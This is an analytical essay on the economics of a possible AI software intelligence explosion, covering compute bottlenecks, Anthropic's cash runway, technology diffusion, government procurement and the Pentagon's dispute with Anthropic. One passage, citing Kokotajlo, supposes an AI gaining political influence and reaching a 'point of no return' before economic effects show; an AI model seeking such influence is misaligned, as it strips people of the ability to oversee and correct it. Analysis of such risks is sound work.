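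Even an elasticity of exactly 1 would make an explosion harder. Chips would set no ceiling, but only labour's share of research effort would feed back into the loop. If computing power accounts for two thirds of that effort, the return to research has to exceed 3, instead of 1, for an explosion. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. Davidson and Houlden also assume an elasticity of 1, but they cut the return by only a quarter when experimental compute stops growing. They argue that full-size experiments are the most informative, and that companies have not been able to run more of those because the models grew along with the chips. A cut of two thirds would have put their final figure well below 1.

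Davidson answered an earlier version of the objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a few months before Whitfill and Wu's study appeared. That version, from Epoch AI, borrowed an elasticity of 0.7 from American manufacturing. Davidson calculates that, with this elasticity, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could make software progress only about six times as fast. With an elasticity of 0.83, the ceiling would be about thirtyfold. Davidson finds any ceiling below tenfold implausible because good researchers can do so much with the same chips. They can catch mistakes before an experiment starts, stop it once the answer is clear, or try the idea on a small model and extrapolate. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.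 By this reasoning, Whitfill and Wu's estimate of zero is hard to take literally, since it would mean that no amount of extra talent could speed up research.

Davidson's best argument is historical. For ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of nearly full-size experiments that anyone could run fell, yet algorithms kept improving. This is good evidence against the strictest version of the bottleneck argument. But the number of researchers grew only severalfold over the same period, not a millionfold, so the shortage might still stop millions of researchers even though thousands could work around it.

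Davidson accepts part of this, and thinks a shortage of chips will most likely make little difference early on but a great deal once research labour has grown about 100,000-fold. Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that, despite the bottleneck, software improvements alone could be worth at least 100,000 times as much training compute within a year. Nobody has yet run the obvious test of giving similar research teams very different amounts of computing power and comparing what they discover.

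### What customers provide besides money

Customers also supply data. They bring a company problems that its own staff would not think of, and their complaints show where its models fail. Chan and colleagues report that new internet data will probably arrive too slowly after 2028 to sustain AI progress even at its present pace. In mathematics and coding, companies get around this by having models learn from their own successful attempts. Much of AI research is similar, since an agent can change a training method and test whether it improves the result. The company also has unmatched records of how its own engineers work. Cunningham and colleagues mention research suggesting that most algorithmic progress has let models learn more from existing data, in which case data may not run short.

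A company without customers could probably find enough data to train better AI researchers. It would have more trouble finding data on biology, where feedback is slow and expensive, or on the details of settling insurance claims. Losing its customers would push it towards the narrow capabilities that speed up research and leave it with less to sell later.

Using chips for research can also mean giving up sales, because a chip can't serve a customer and run an AI researcher at the same time. According to press reports that Williams cites, Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $5.6 billion a month. If the company moved a quarter of the chips that serve customers to research, and sales fell in proportion, it would lose $1.4 billion in revenue a month.

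Internal use probably costs less than that so far. At OpenAI's median of $2,400 a day per researcher, 3,000 researchers would use about $150 million of AI a month. But usage has been growing very quickly, and ten times as much would cost $1.5 billion a month at list prices. List prices are the right measure only if customers are waiting for those chips. If demand is slack, running research on chips that would otherwise sit idle costs little more than the electricity. Weak sales therefore make it cheaper to devote chips to the loop, as long as the company can still pay the rent on them.

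### How many months the money would last

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before the company listed its shares, allows a rough estimate of how long it could run without customers. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts its cash at $131 billion. Williams reports that Anthropic made its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, on revenue of $11.6 billion. Its operating costs for the quarter, including staff and computing, were therefore below that, or less than $3.9 billion a month. If every customer had left at the end of June and the company had kept spending $3.9 billion a month, the cash would have lasted 34 months.

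This figure is conservative for a company that stays the same size, since some of those costs came from serving customers. But Anthropic plans to grow, and Mowshowitz puts its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. How long the cash lasts depends on when those payments fall due, so the table uses two invented payment schedules and compares a company with no sales to one whose sales stay at the third-quarter level.

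| Monthly spending | Cash lasts, no sales | Cash lasts, flat sales |
|---|---|---|
| $3.9 billion: the ceiling on costs in the second quarter | 34 months | indefinitely |
| $6.7 billion: $800 billion over ten years | 20 months | about 10 years |
| $13.3 billion: $800 billion over five years | 10 months | 17 months |

The last two rows count only computing costs, so including salaries would shorten those periods. Including the proceeds of the November share sale would lengthen every period in the table, as would canceling or reselling any of the company's commitments.

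Davidson and Houlden's probabilities cover periods of four months and a year. Chan and colleagues calculate that the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half if the return to research is between 1.2 and 1.9 and there is no other bottleneck. A company with enough money for 20 or 34 months could last through any of these periods, but one with enough for 10 months could last through only the four-month one.

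But all of these periods start when AI can do essentially all of the research, which it could not in 2026. Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations in which AI can carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028. A company that gave up its customers in June 2026 and spent $3.9 billion a month would have about ten months of money left in mid-2028. On either of the faster payment schedules, it would already be bankrupt. Anthropic's cash could probably pay for a software intelligence explosion that had already begun, but it would be much less likely to last until one began.

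Customers therefore matter most before research is fully automated. Their spending lets a company reach that point with its cash unspent and more chips than it could otherwise have bought. A slump in sales a year before full automation could damage the loop more than losing every customer a month after it.

### Models that nobody outside can buy

A company might also choose to go without customers for its best models. In November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released (Mills 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). The report drew on more than two dozen sources. People at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

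A model that a company keeps in-house can still do research. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. In the growth model, keeping such a system in-house doesn't change the core loop. But *y*, the response of the company's budget to better models, falls towards zero unless investors will pay for abilities that customers can't use.

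The company could live on revenue from its older models for a while. The table's flat-sales column gives a rough idea of how long, although flat sales may be optimistic if competitors release something better. Williams argues that Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup its computing commitments, several times what it was earning in late 2026. Reaching that with ageing products would be difficult. But Mowshowitz reads the filing as making recursive self-improvement the core of Anthropic's business plan and warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. A company that believes this has a strong reason to continue its research even while its best model earns nothing.

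Some of Mills's sources favour a compromise in which the company would keep the general model to itself and sell narrower products built with it, for office work, science or mathematics. That would bring in some revenue, though probably less than selling the model itself.

A company would also be unlikely to let a model do research without restrictions if it considered the model too dangerous for customers. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said the company had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. OpenAI had already confined Astra to high-security research environments in August, and restrictions like these slow the core loop itself.

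## How slowly customers take up new technology, and whether that matters here

The number of chips an AI company has when AI can first do all of the research, and the loop could begin to run by itself, depends partly on how fast customers took up new models before then. Economists call the spread of a technology among its possible users diffusion, and the diffusion lag is the time between a technology becoming available and its wide, productive use. For many of the inventions that changed whole economies, this lag lasted decades.

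People often confuse four things when they talk about diffusion: first use, intensity of use, spending and productivity. At an imaginary insurance company, first use comes one January, when a claims handler tries a free chatbot. A year later, 500 handlers use AI for two hours a day, and the company pays the supplier $3 million a year. In the third year, after managers have changed how claims move through the office, each employee settles more claims, so productivity rises. If a survey's only question were whether the company used AI, the answer would be "yes" every year.

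The economic loop depends on customers' payments. The supplier can spend the $3 million on chips long before the insurer becomes more productive, although an insurer that never sees a benefit will eventually cancel.

### Why earlier technologies took decades

The economic historian Paul David explained in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) why electricity took so long to change factories. Thomas Edison's company opened a power station in New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power that drove American factory machinery. Their share reached half around 1920, and manufacturing productivity surged over the next decade.

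A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. The first owners to buy an electric motor usually replaced the steam engine with it and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel but changed little else. The large gains came when factories gave each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, factories could be light and single-storey because they didn't have to carry heavy shafts, and one department could stop without stopping the others. Switching to separate motors often required a new building, and an owner whose old factory still made money had little reason to replace it. David calculated that the spread of these motors accounted for about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s.

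In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over nearly two centuries. They found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average. The lag was shorter for newer technologies, at roughly a decade and a half for personal computers. These lags measure only the time until a country first used a technology. In later work with Martí Mestieri, Comin found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they started using new technologies, but falling further behind in how much they used them.

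Productivity can even fall before it rises. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve in a 2021 paper of that name. Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce $10 million of goods a year, and the firm moves ten of them from their usual work to redesigning its processes around a new technology. Output drops to $9 million, and measured productivity falls by 10% because the firm's accounts don't count the new processes as output. A few years later the same 100 people produce $12 million, and productivity seems to leap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated that counting the hidden investment that went with computers and software would have put American productivity about 16% above its official level at the end of 2017.

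Computers are the closest precedent for AI. The economist Robert Solow wrote in 1987, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics" (quoted in Fortune). The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* (2026), reprinted from *The Economist*, attributes much of America's productivity revival in the 1990s to retailers, who used computers to transform logistics and stock control.

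In all of these cases, most of the delay came from reorganising the work, but suppliers could earn money before that happened. A motor maker earned its money when the factory installed the motor, even if the owner put it where it was not most useful.

### How far AI had spread by autumn 2026

Most offices can use AI on computers they already have, so first use can spread quickly. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that, as of early May, 19.8% of American firms had used AI in the previous two weeks. By early October the figure was 24.6%, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The rate is higher among large firms. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) calculated an average of 40.7% over the six latest surveys for firms with at least 250 employees.

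Estimates of AI adoption in the US for late 2025 range from 18% to 78%, and Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, attributes the range to how surveys weight firms. The Census Bureau counts every firm equally, and about 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees. Firms with at least 250 employees make up only 0.9% of firms but employ 56% of the workforce, and they use AI the most. A survey that weights firms by number of employees therefore gives a much higher result.

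Another measure of adoption comes from Ramp, which handles corporate spending and tracks the share of its business customers that pay for AI. That share was 55.9% in September 2026, according to Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026). Ramp's customers are not a random sample of American businesses, and the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) notes that the measure misses free tools and AI features inside other software.

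| What the figure counts | Share | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms that used AI in the past two weeks | 24.6% | Sept.–Oct. 2026 | Kent Applied |
| Ramp's business customers that paid for AI | 55.9% | Sept. 2026 | Benaich |
| US workers whose employer uses AI | 78% | Nov. 2025 | Allen |
| US workers who use generative AI at work | 41% | Nov. 2025 | Allen |
| US workers who used it daily in the past week | 12% | Nov. 2025 | Allen |

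Adoption trends are also hard to read because the Census Bureau changed its question in November 2025. It had asked firms about AI "in producing goods or services", and *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. When the Bureau began asking about AI in any business function, the share jumped to about 18%. In October 2026 an executive order made the Bureau replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", so the next few results may also be hard to compare.

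AI use remains shallow in most places. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that 57% of firms using AI did so in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, estimates that AI assisted 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, compared with the 4% forecasters had expected.

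The effects on productivity were smaller still. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69% of their firms used AI, but 89% of the executives reported no effect on productivity over the previous three years, and more than 90% reported none on employment. The executives themselves used AI for an average of only an hour and a half a week.

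Yotzov and colleagues calculated an average gain of 0.29% over three years from the answers, counting "no impact" as zero, a small effect (less than 5%) as 2.5%, and a large one as 7.5%. The scale is coarse, and an executive whose firm had gained half a per cent could easily have chosen "no impact". The employment result is firmer, because the Census Bureau got almost the same answer from a different, much larger sample. Tabarrok reports that 95.7% of firms in that survey said AI had not changed their headcount over the previous six months.

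Later evidence is a little more positive. In a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026, described by Benaich, 37% of respondents credited AI with some increase in operating profit. But over a third of respondents worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary firms. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas also saw signs of AI in American productivity figures after a large upward revision in March 2026. In October, Todd still found no large effects on GDP or employment.

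### How revenue can soar while productivity barely moves

Suppliers' revenue grew at a completely different pace. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, combine the annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, which is recent revenue extrapolated to a full year:

| Date | Combined annualised revenue | Growth to the next date, as a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | $2.1 billion | 3.1-fold |
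| Start of 2025 | $6.5 billion | 4.7-fold |
| Start of 2026 | $30 billion | 7.5-fold |
| August 2026 | $105 billion | |

Threefold growth a year, the figure in the earlier calculations, is therefore on the low side for this period. Todd notes that superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, had expected about $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Accounting inflates the total somewhat, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud platforms while OpenAI counts only its own share. But it can't explain most of the growth, since Anthropic's own revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*.

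The surveys and the revenue figures conflict less than they seem to. The executives answered no later than January 2026, when the two companies were earning about $30 billion a year. More than 70% of the revenue the companies had by August came after that, so the executives were describing a period when businesses were buying much less AI.

The economy is also so large that a tiny gain in productivity can pay for a lot of AI. Executives in the United States, Britain and Germany reported average gains of between 0.24% and 0.29%. The American economy produces roughly $30 trillion a year, so a 0.24% gain is worth about $72 billion, more than twice what OpenAI and Anthropic were then earning worldwide. This calculation is rough, because it applies an average across firms to an entire economy. Still, it shows that customers could have been getting good value from AI while nine in ten executives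 noticed nothing.

A few heavy users can also bring in a lot of revenue without affecting the typical firm. Between November 2025 and October 2026, the share of American firms using AI rose by about two fifths, while the two suppliers' revenue more than tripled in the first eight months of 2026. Households and foreign customers account for some of the difference, but much of it probably came from firms that already used AI and started using far more of it. When Anthropic raised $30 billion early in 2026, it reported that the number of customers spending over $100,000 a year had grown sevenfold in a year, and that more than 500 were spending over $1 million, up from a dozen two years before.

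Firms may also pay for AI while they are still working out how to use it, as factory owners did with electric motors. That revenue is less secure, because these firms have not yet benefited and will stop paying if reorganising their work around AI fails or takes too long.

AI revenue can't outgrow the productivity gains from AI indefinitely. The executives in the four countries expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. A gain of that size across the whole world economy, which is about $115 trillion, would be worth about $1.6 trillion a year. If the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled each year for two more years, it would reach about $950 billion, well over half of that gain. A third year of tripling would take it past the full $1.6 trillion. So either the executives' forecast is much too low, or revenue growth has to slow sharply before the end of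 the decade. The forecast may well be too low, since the executives answered before most of the 2026 boom, and British executives had already raised theirs from 1.5% to 1.9% within a year.

### When slow uptake is only a delay

The important number for the loop is *y*, which measures how strongly a company's budget responds to better models. Revenue can also grow because customers find new uses for the models they already have, and You and Bye expect that revenue would keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving. They ask whether each new level of ability starts its own wave of adoption. If it does, customers could still be adopting the last level when the next wave begins.

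To see the effect of slow adoption in that case, suppose that the amount customers would pay for the best models, if they had already found every use for them, triples each year. Suppose also that each year customers close only a fixed share of the gap between what they pay and that amount.

| Share of the gap closed each year | Revenue as a share of potential | How far revenue lags behind |
|---|---|---|
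| Half | 60% | 6 months |
| A fifth | 27% | 14 months |
| A tenth | 14% | 21 months |

Once growth is steady, revenue triples every year in all three rows. Slow customers leave the company with much less money at any given date, but they don't reduce this growth rate. Even the slowest customers delay its revenue by less than two years, because closing a tenth of a very large gap still brings in a lot of money.

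The outcome is different if spending can grow only so fast. Firms have a limited number of managers who can redesign work, and perhaps total purchases can at most double in a year. Revenue would then fall another four or five months behind its potential every year. At the recent pace of 14 index points a year, doubling means growth of about 5% per point, compared with almost 8% for tripling. Even if better models caused all of that growth, 5% would be below the earlier break-even rate of 6.4%, unless the money also bought experiments and AI researchers.

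Up to the summer of 2026 there was no sign of such a limit, since growth had sped up every year. But You and Bye suggest that coding agents became widely useful around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, and that this may have caused a one-time spurt in growth. ChatGPT caused a similar spurt at OpenAI, raising revenue from at most tens of millions of dollars a year to $1 billion in 2023, after which growth slowed to threefold. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's growth did slow in the third quarter of 2026.

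Extra revenue also stops helping at some point. The supply of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, so if the whole industry's revenue grows sevenfold in a year, much of the additional money must go into higher prices or remain unspent until factories can make more chips. In such a year, slower adoption by customers would barely slow the feedback loop, though it would matter more if chips were plentiful and money was short.

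In a software intelligence explosion, customers would adopt new models too slowly for their spending to speed it up or slow it down. If models made several years of progress in four months, a customer who closes a fifth of the gap between the technology they use and the best available in a year would have paid for almost none of that progress by the end of the four months.

### Whether progress itself depends on deployment

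The effects of slow adoption discussed so far are all financial. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that slow deployment also holds back AI itself. They distinguish four stages: inventing a method, building a product with it, getting people to use the product, and changing organisations to make good use of it. Each stage has its own pace, and the pace of the later ones depends on how quickly people and institutions change.

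Their argument about progress is that developers can learn some things only from use. A self-driving car company, for example, can't discover every rare danger in a simulator, so it has to put cars on a few streets, study what goes wrong and then expand the area. It can't hurry, because mistakes can kill people. Similarly, experienced staff know many things that nobody has written down, so an AI company has to work with them to learn what their jobs involve. By this account, an AI may do very well in a professional exam and still be far from able to do the job.

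This argument is good for insurance, medicine and driving, but weaker for AI research, where the company is its own first user and a failed experiment wastes some computing time without hurting anyone. In Cunningham and colleagues' terms, Narayanan and Kapoor give a strong reason to expect slow progress in broad capability, but a much weaker reason to expect slow progress in the narrow capability that drives the core loop. Revenue so far is also evidence against a decades-long delay before customers pay, although a long delay before productivity rises is still quite possible.

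The contrary case is that AI could do something decisive before its economic effects appear. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo defines a "point of no return" at which people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Faster economic growth and the point of no return would both follow from advances in AI, but perhaps from different advances and after different delays. Speeding up world growth would require companies to design products, build factories and compete with established firms, which could take years. An AI that gained political influence, or a government that kept its best systems to itself, might bring about the point of no return much sooner.

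Kokotajlo also describes a case much like slow diffusion combined with a fast research loop, in which inventions take years to spread, but research speeds up so much in the meantime that far better technology exists by the time the old inventions reach the market. World growth might then go from 3% a year to 300% without settling at 30% in between. Kokotajlo compares this to the European empires, which ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, a century and a half before world growth picked up. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on this example, and it differs from AI in an important way because conquest often paid for itself.

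The argument shows that AI research need not be slow just because productivity figures are flat, but it doesn't show that research can do without customers. In Kokotajlo's own scenario with long deployment lags, weaker AI systems are already extremely profitable. Customers still have to buy enough AI to pay for the chips, even if the benefit doesn't yet show in the economy as a whole.

### Whether software developers could pay for it alone

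Software developers are the customers most likely to take up new AI models quickly. The information industry, which includes software publishing, has one of the highest rates of AI adoption, and Allen suggests that demand from a few areas such as software engineering might be enough to justify the investment in AI. A model that writes better code is worth more to developers and also speeds up AI research, so even a narrow improvement gives the AI company something to sell.

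Developers probably already account for a large part of the revenue, but nobody outside the companies knows exactly how much. PitchBook (2026) puts Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at $2.5 billion a year. Anthropic's total was $14 billion when it raised its $30 billion, so if the two figures describe about the same time, the agent brought in a little under a fifth of revenue. Coding's total share is higher, because many developers use Claude through other companies' tools.

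Whether they could afford the cost depends on how much each would have to spend. The world has about 30 million professional developers. Anthropic has committed to spending about $800 billion on computing, which over five years is $160 billion a year, or about $5,300 per developer. A firm that pays a developer $100,000 could reasonably spend that much for even a modest gain in output. But Anthropic is only one company, and the economic loop requires budgets that keep growing. If spending tripled every year, $5,300 would become $16,000 after one year, $48,000 after two and over $140,000 after three, which is more than most developers earn.

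So developers could plausibly pay for the next round or two of investment. To go further, AI companies would have to capture much of the money that now goes to developers' pay, sell to many other professions, or make software so cheap that the world buys far more of it. Spending on AI may be able to exceed salaries, since OpenAI's median researcher was already using about $600,000 worth a year at list prices in 2026. If a million developers elsewhere spent that much, AI companies would take in $600 billion a year. But OpenAI doesn't pay itself list prices, and few employers have research budgets like OpenAI's.

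Revenue also depends on prices, which better algorithms tend to push down, and on how much more AI people buy when it gets cheaper. If the price halves and customers buy 2.8 times as much, revenue rises by 40%. If they buy only 1.4 times as much, it falls by 30%. Developers may be closer to the first case while they still have a backlog of software they want to build. A law firm that needs a fixed number of contracts checked is probably closer to the second.

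AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* describes price changes in both directions. In September 2026 Anthropic made it much cheaper for customers to reuse text that a model had already processed, and cancelled a planned 50% price increase for Claude Sonnet 5. But Anthropic charges by the token, a small piece of text, and its newer models divide the same text into about 30% more tokens. If the price per token stays the same, a customer pays about 30% more for the same document.

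Competition determines who benefits from lower costs. If a rival can offer an equally good model a few months later, the price of models that good falls towards the cost of running them, and customers get most of the gain. Productivity could then rise while suppliers' revenue stagnates, the reverse of what happened in early 2026. An AI company can avoid this only by repeatedly offering something its rivals can't yet match, so it has a commercial reason to run the research loop as fast as it can.

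Lower prices also affect how many chips the company can use for research. Suppose better algorithms halve both the price and the running cost of a model, and customers buy only 1.4 times as much. Revenue falls by 30%, but the company also needs 30% fewer chips to serve its customers. It can use the freed chips for research, which gives the core loop more computing power, but it has less money for new chips, which weakens the economic loop.

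## Government and large institutions as buyers

Governments often can't quickly take advantage of lower prices or better models, because public money must pass through several stages before an agency can spend it. How much this slows the economic loop depends on how long those stages take and how much of AI companies' revenue comes from governments.

### How a government buys

Suppose an American agency that pays disability benefits wants a model to read medical records. It has to go through six steps:

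1. **Budget request.** The agency estimates the cost and asks for the money. The Congressional Research Service says this work starts about ten months before the president sends a budget to Congress in February.
2. **Appropriation.** Congress is supposed to pass the spending bills by 1 October, when the financial year begins. It has passed them all on time in only four years since the mid-1970s. Otherwise it usually passes a stopgap law, under which agencies generally can't start new projects.
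3. **Security approval.** A cloud service needs clearance from a federal programme called FedRAMP. The government's purchasing agency, the General Services Administration, said in 2025 that it had cut this review from more than a year to about five weeks.
4. **Tender.** The agency publishes what it wants and compares the bids.
5. **Contract.** The agency picks a supplier and signs, unless a losing bidder protests. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, looked at 129 weapons-related contracts in 2018 and found that tender and award together had taken anything from under a month to over four years. In the European Union the average was 96 days in 2021, up from about 63 a decade earlier, according to the European Court of Auditors.
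6. **Integration.** Engineers connect the model to the agency's records, and staff learn to use it.

The first two steps take about 18 months, and the whole process can easily take two years. Between February 2025 and June 2026, Anthropic released a major new model about every four months. If the agency had planned its project around Claude 3.7 Sonnet in spring 2025, it could not have spent any of the new money before October 2026, when the model already had at least four successors.

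An agency can avoid some of this mismatch by buying access to whatever model its supplier currently offers. Once it has a budget and approved suppliers, it can also change models quickly. In June 2026 the Pentagon said it had moved at least two thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models in under four months (Fortune, 2026). The budget cycle mainly delays a government's first large purchase and any large increase after that.

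A bank or a hospital group can buy without a legislature's approval, but the purchase still has to fit an annual budget and pass a security review, and often has to go out to tender. Its delays are usually shorter than a government's but longer than those of the firms in the adoption surveys.

### When the government was almost the only customer

Economists use the term demand-pull for the idea that companies research the problems they expect customers to pay to solve, and that sales fund the research. Jacob Schmookler made the best-known case for this in *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966), which showed that patents on railway equipment rose and fell with investment in railways. Critics replied that people want many things that nobody knows how to make, so demand alone can't explain when an invention arrives.

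The history of the integrated circuit, which puts many electronic components on one chip, supports both sides. The American armed forces wanted smaller electronics in the late 1950s and paid for several research programmes. But Texas Instruments and Fairchild developed the circuits that succeeded, largely with their own money. The military's main contribution was to buy them when hardly anyone else would. The Air Force needed light, reliable guidance computers for its Minuteman II missiles, and NASA needed them for the Apollo spacecraft.

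John Tilton collected the industry's figures in *International Diffusion of Technology* (1971). The last two columns can be calculated from the others, and defence includes the space programme.

| Year | Output | Average price | Defence share | Defence purchases | Other purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | $50.00 | 100% | $4 million | none |
| 1963 | $16 million | $31.60 | 94% | $15 million | $1 million |
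| 1964 | $41 million | $18.50 | 85% | $35 million | $6 million |
| 1965 | $79 million | $8.33 | 72% | $57 million | $22 million |
| 1966 | $148 million | $5.05 | 53% | $78 million | $70 million |
| 1967 | $228 million | $3.32 | 43% | $98 million | $130 million |
| 1968 | $312 million | $2.33 | 37% | $115 million | $197 million |

The integrated circuit industry depended on government purchases for about four years. Those purchases kept growing afterward, but commercial purchases grew much faster once a circuit cost a few dollars. If Congress had delayed Minuteman II and Apollo by two years, manufacturers would have had almost no revenue from integrated circuits during that time.

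The table can't show how much of the fall in price the orders caused. Large orders gave manufacturers practice, which lowered their costs, but engineers were also improving the process for other reasons, and lower prices brought in more orders.

Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Linn avoided this problem in *Market Size in Innovation* (2004), a study of the drug industry. They used changes in demand caused by the ageing of the American population, not by new drugs. They worked out how much people of each age spent on some thirty categories of drug, then combined this with changes in the size and income of each age group to calculate how the potential market for each category had changed between 1970 and 2000. For example, the market for drugs that middle-aged people take grew when the large generation born after the Second World War reached middle age.

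One study found that a 1% larger potential market brought about 6% more new drugs, or about 4% more excluding generics. Pierre Dubois and colleagues later used international sales data to estimate an increase of only about 0.23% for each 1% of expected revenue. Both studies support demand-pull, but their estimates of its strength differ by a factor of more than fifteen. Because both compare one kind of drug with another, some of the response may be research that companies moved from shrinking markets to growing ones.

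Amy Finkelstein's 2004 study of vaccines examines a case closer to government purchasing, because health policy created the demand. When American policies raised the expected use of certain vaccines, clinical trials of new vaccines against the same diseases rose about 2.5-fold. Finkelstein found no similar rise in earlier-stage research, which suggests that companies mostly developed existing ideas.

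### How much governments buy from AI companies

Government was the chip industry's main customer in 1962, but it is a minor customer of the AI industry in 2026. Government contracts make up less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to the company's share-sale prospectus, as reported in International Business Times' *Anthropic Says Government Tensions Could Hurt Its Business* (2026). If the company's revenue is tripling every year, it grows by 1% in a little over three days, so losing every government customer would set the company back by about that long.

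Individual contracts are also small compared with what Anthropic spends. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025 (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). Its future leases for computing and infrastructure total $417 billion (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, 2026), about 2,000 times as much. OpenAI, Google and xAI also won Pentagon contracts of up to $200 million each in summer 2025. Even if OpenAI and Anthropic had received the full value of theirs in a single year, the $400 million would have been about 0.4% of their combined annualised revenue in August 2026.

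In August 2025 the General Services Administration announced that civilian agencies could use ChatGPT or Claude for $1 each for a year. Many officials could therefore start using AI without adding anything to research budgets.

The 1% understates what governments would have bought from Anthropic, because in February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its models. In March the company's finance chief, Krishna Rao, told a court that hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue from defence work alone might be at risk, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. But $500 million would be only 1.5% of the roughly $33 billion Anthropic took in over the first nine months of the year.

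Other companies depend on governments far more. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) draws a contrast with SpaceX, which told investors that good relations with American agencies were critical to its business. Slow procurement could seriously hold back a company like SpaceX, but it barely affects *y*, how much the budget responds to better models, at a company that sells mainly to software developers and other businesses.

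### What losing a government cost Anthropic

Trump's order came out of a dispute over how the military could use Claude. Anthropic's terms prohibited using it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted a contract that allowed all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused on 26 February. Hegseth formally declared the company a supply-chain risk on 3 March, and three days later the Pentagon ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

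The government also banned defence contractors from any dealings with Anthropic, even ones unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Dan Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, told Fortune (2026) that businesses would now "put pencils down" on Anthropic projects. Rao estimated that the government's actions could cut Anthropic's 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

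Anthropic's sales grew rapidly despite the dispute. By the end of May, its annualised revenue had passed $47 billion, more than three times its February level (SiliconANGLE, 2026). So Ives was wrong about businesses as a whole. Rao may still have been right, because nobody knows how much the company would have sold without the dispute. If it lost $3 billion in sales over the first nine months, its revenue would otherwise have been about 9% higher. If revenue triples every year, that gap amounts to a delay of about a month.

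The episode is a good test of losing a government's own orders, but a poor test of a full boycott by everyone who works for that government. The most dangerous part of the ban was the threat to Anthropic's chip supply. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) pointed out that Hegseth's announcement, taken literally, would have forced a company whose chips were vital to Anthropic's survival to stop selling to it. Losing those chips would have weakened both the core loop and the economic loop, and extra sales to software developers could not have made up for it. A government that buys very little AI can therefore still threaten an AI company through the other things it buys.

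The courts have split on the government's actions. In August the California court, which called the government's record "slim", largely sided with Anthropic. It found that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its right to free speech, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). But the Pentagon had also relied on a separate procurement law, and on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation made under that law by two votes to one. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request appeared to be still undecided on 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before.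 Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree, since it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

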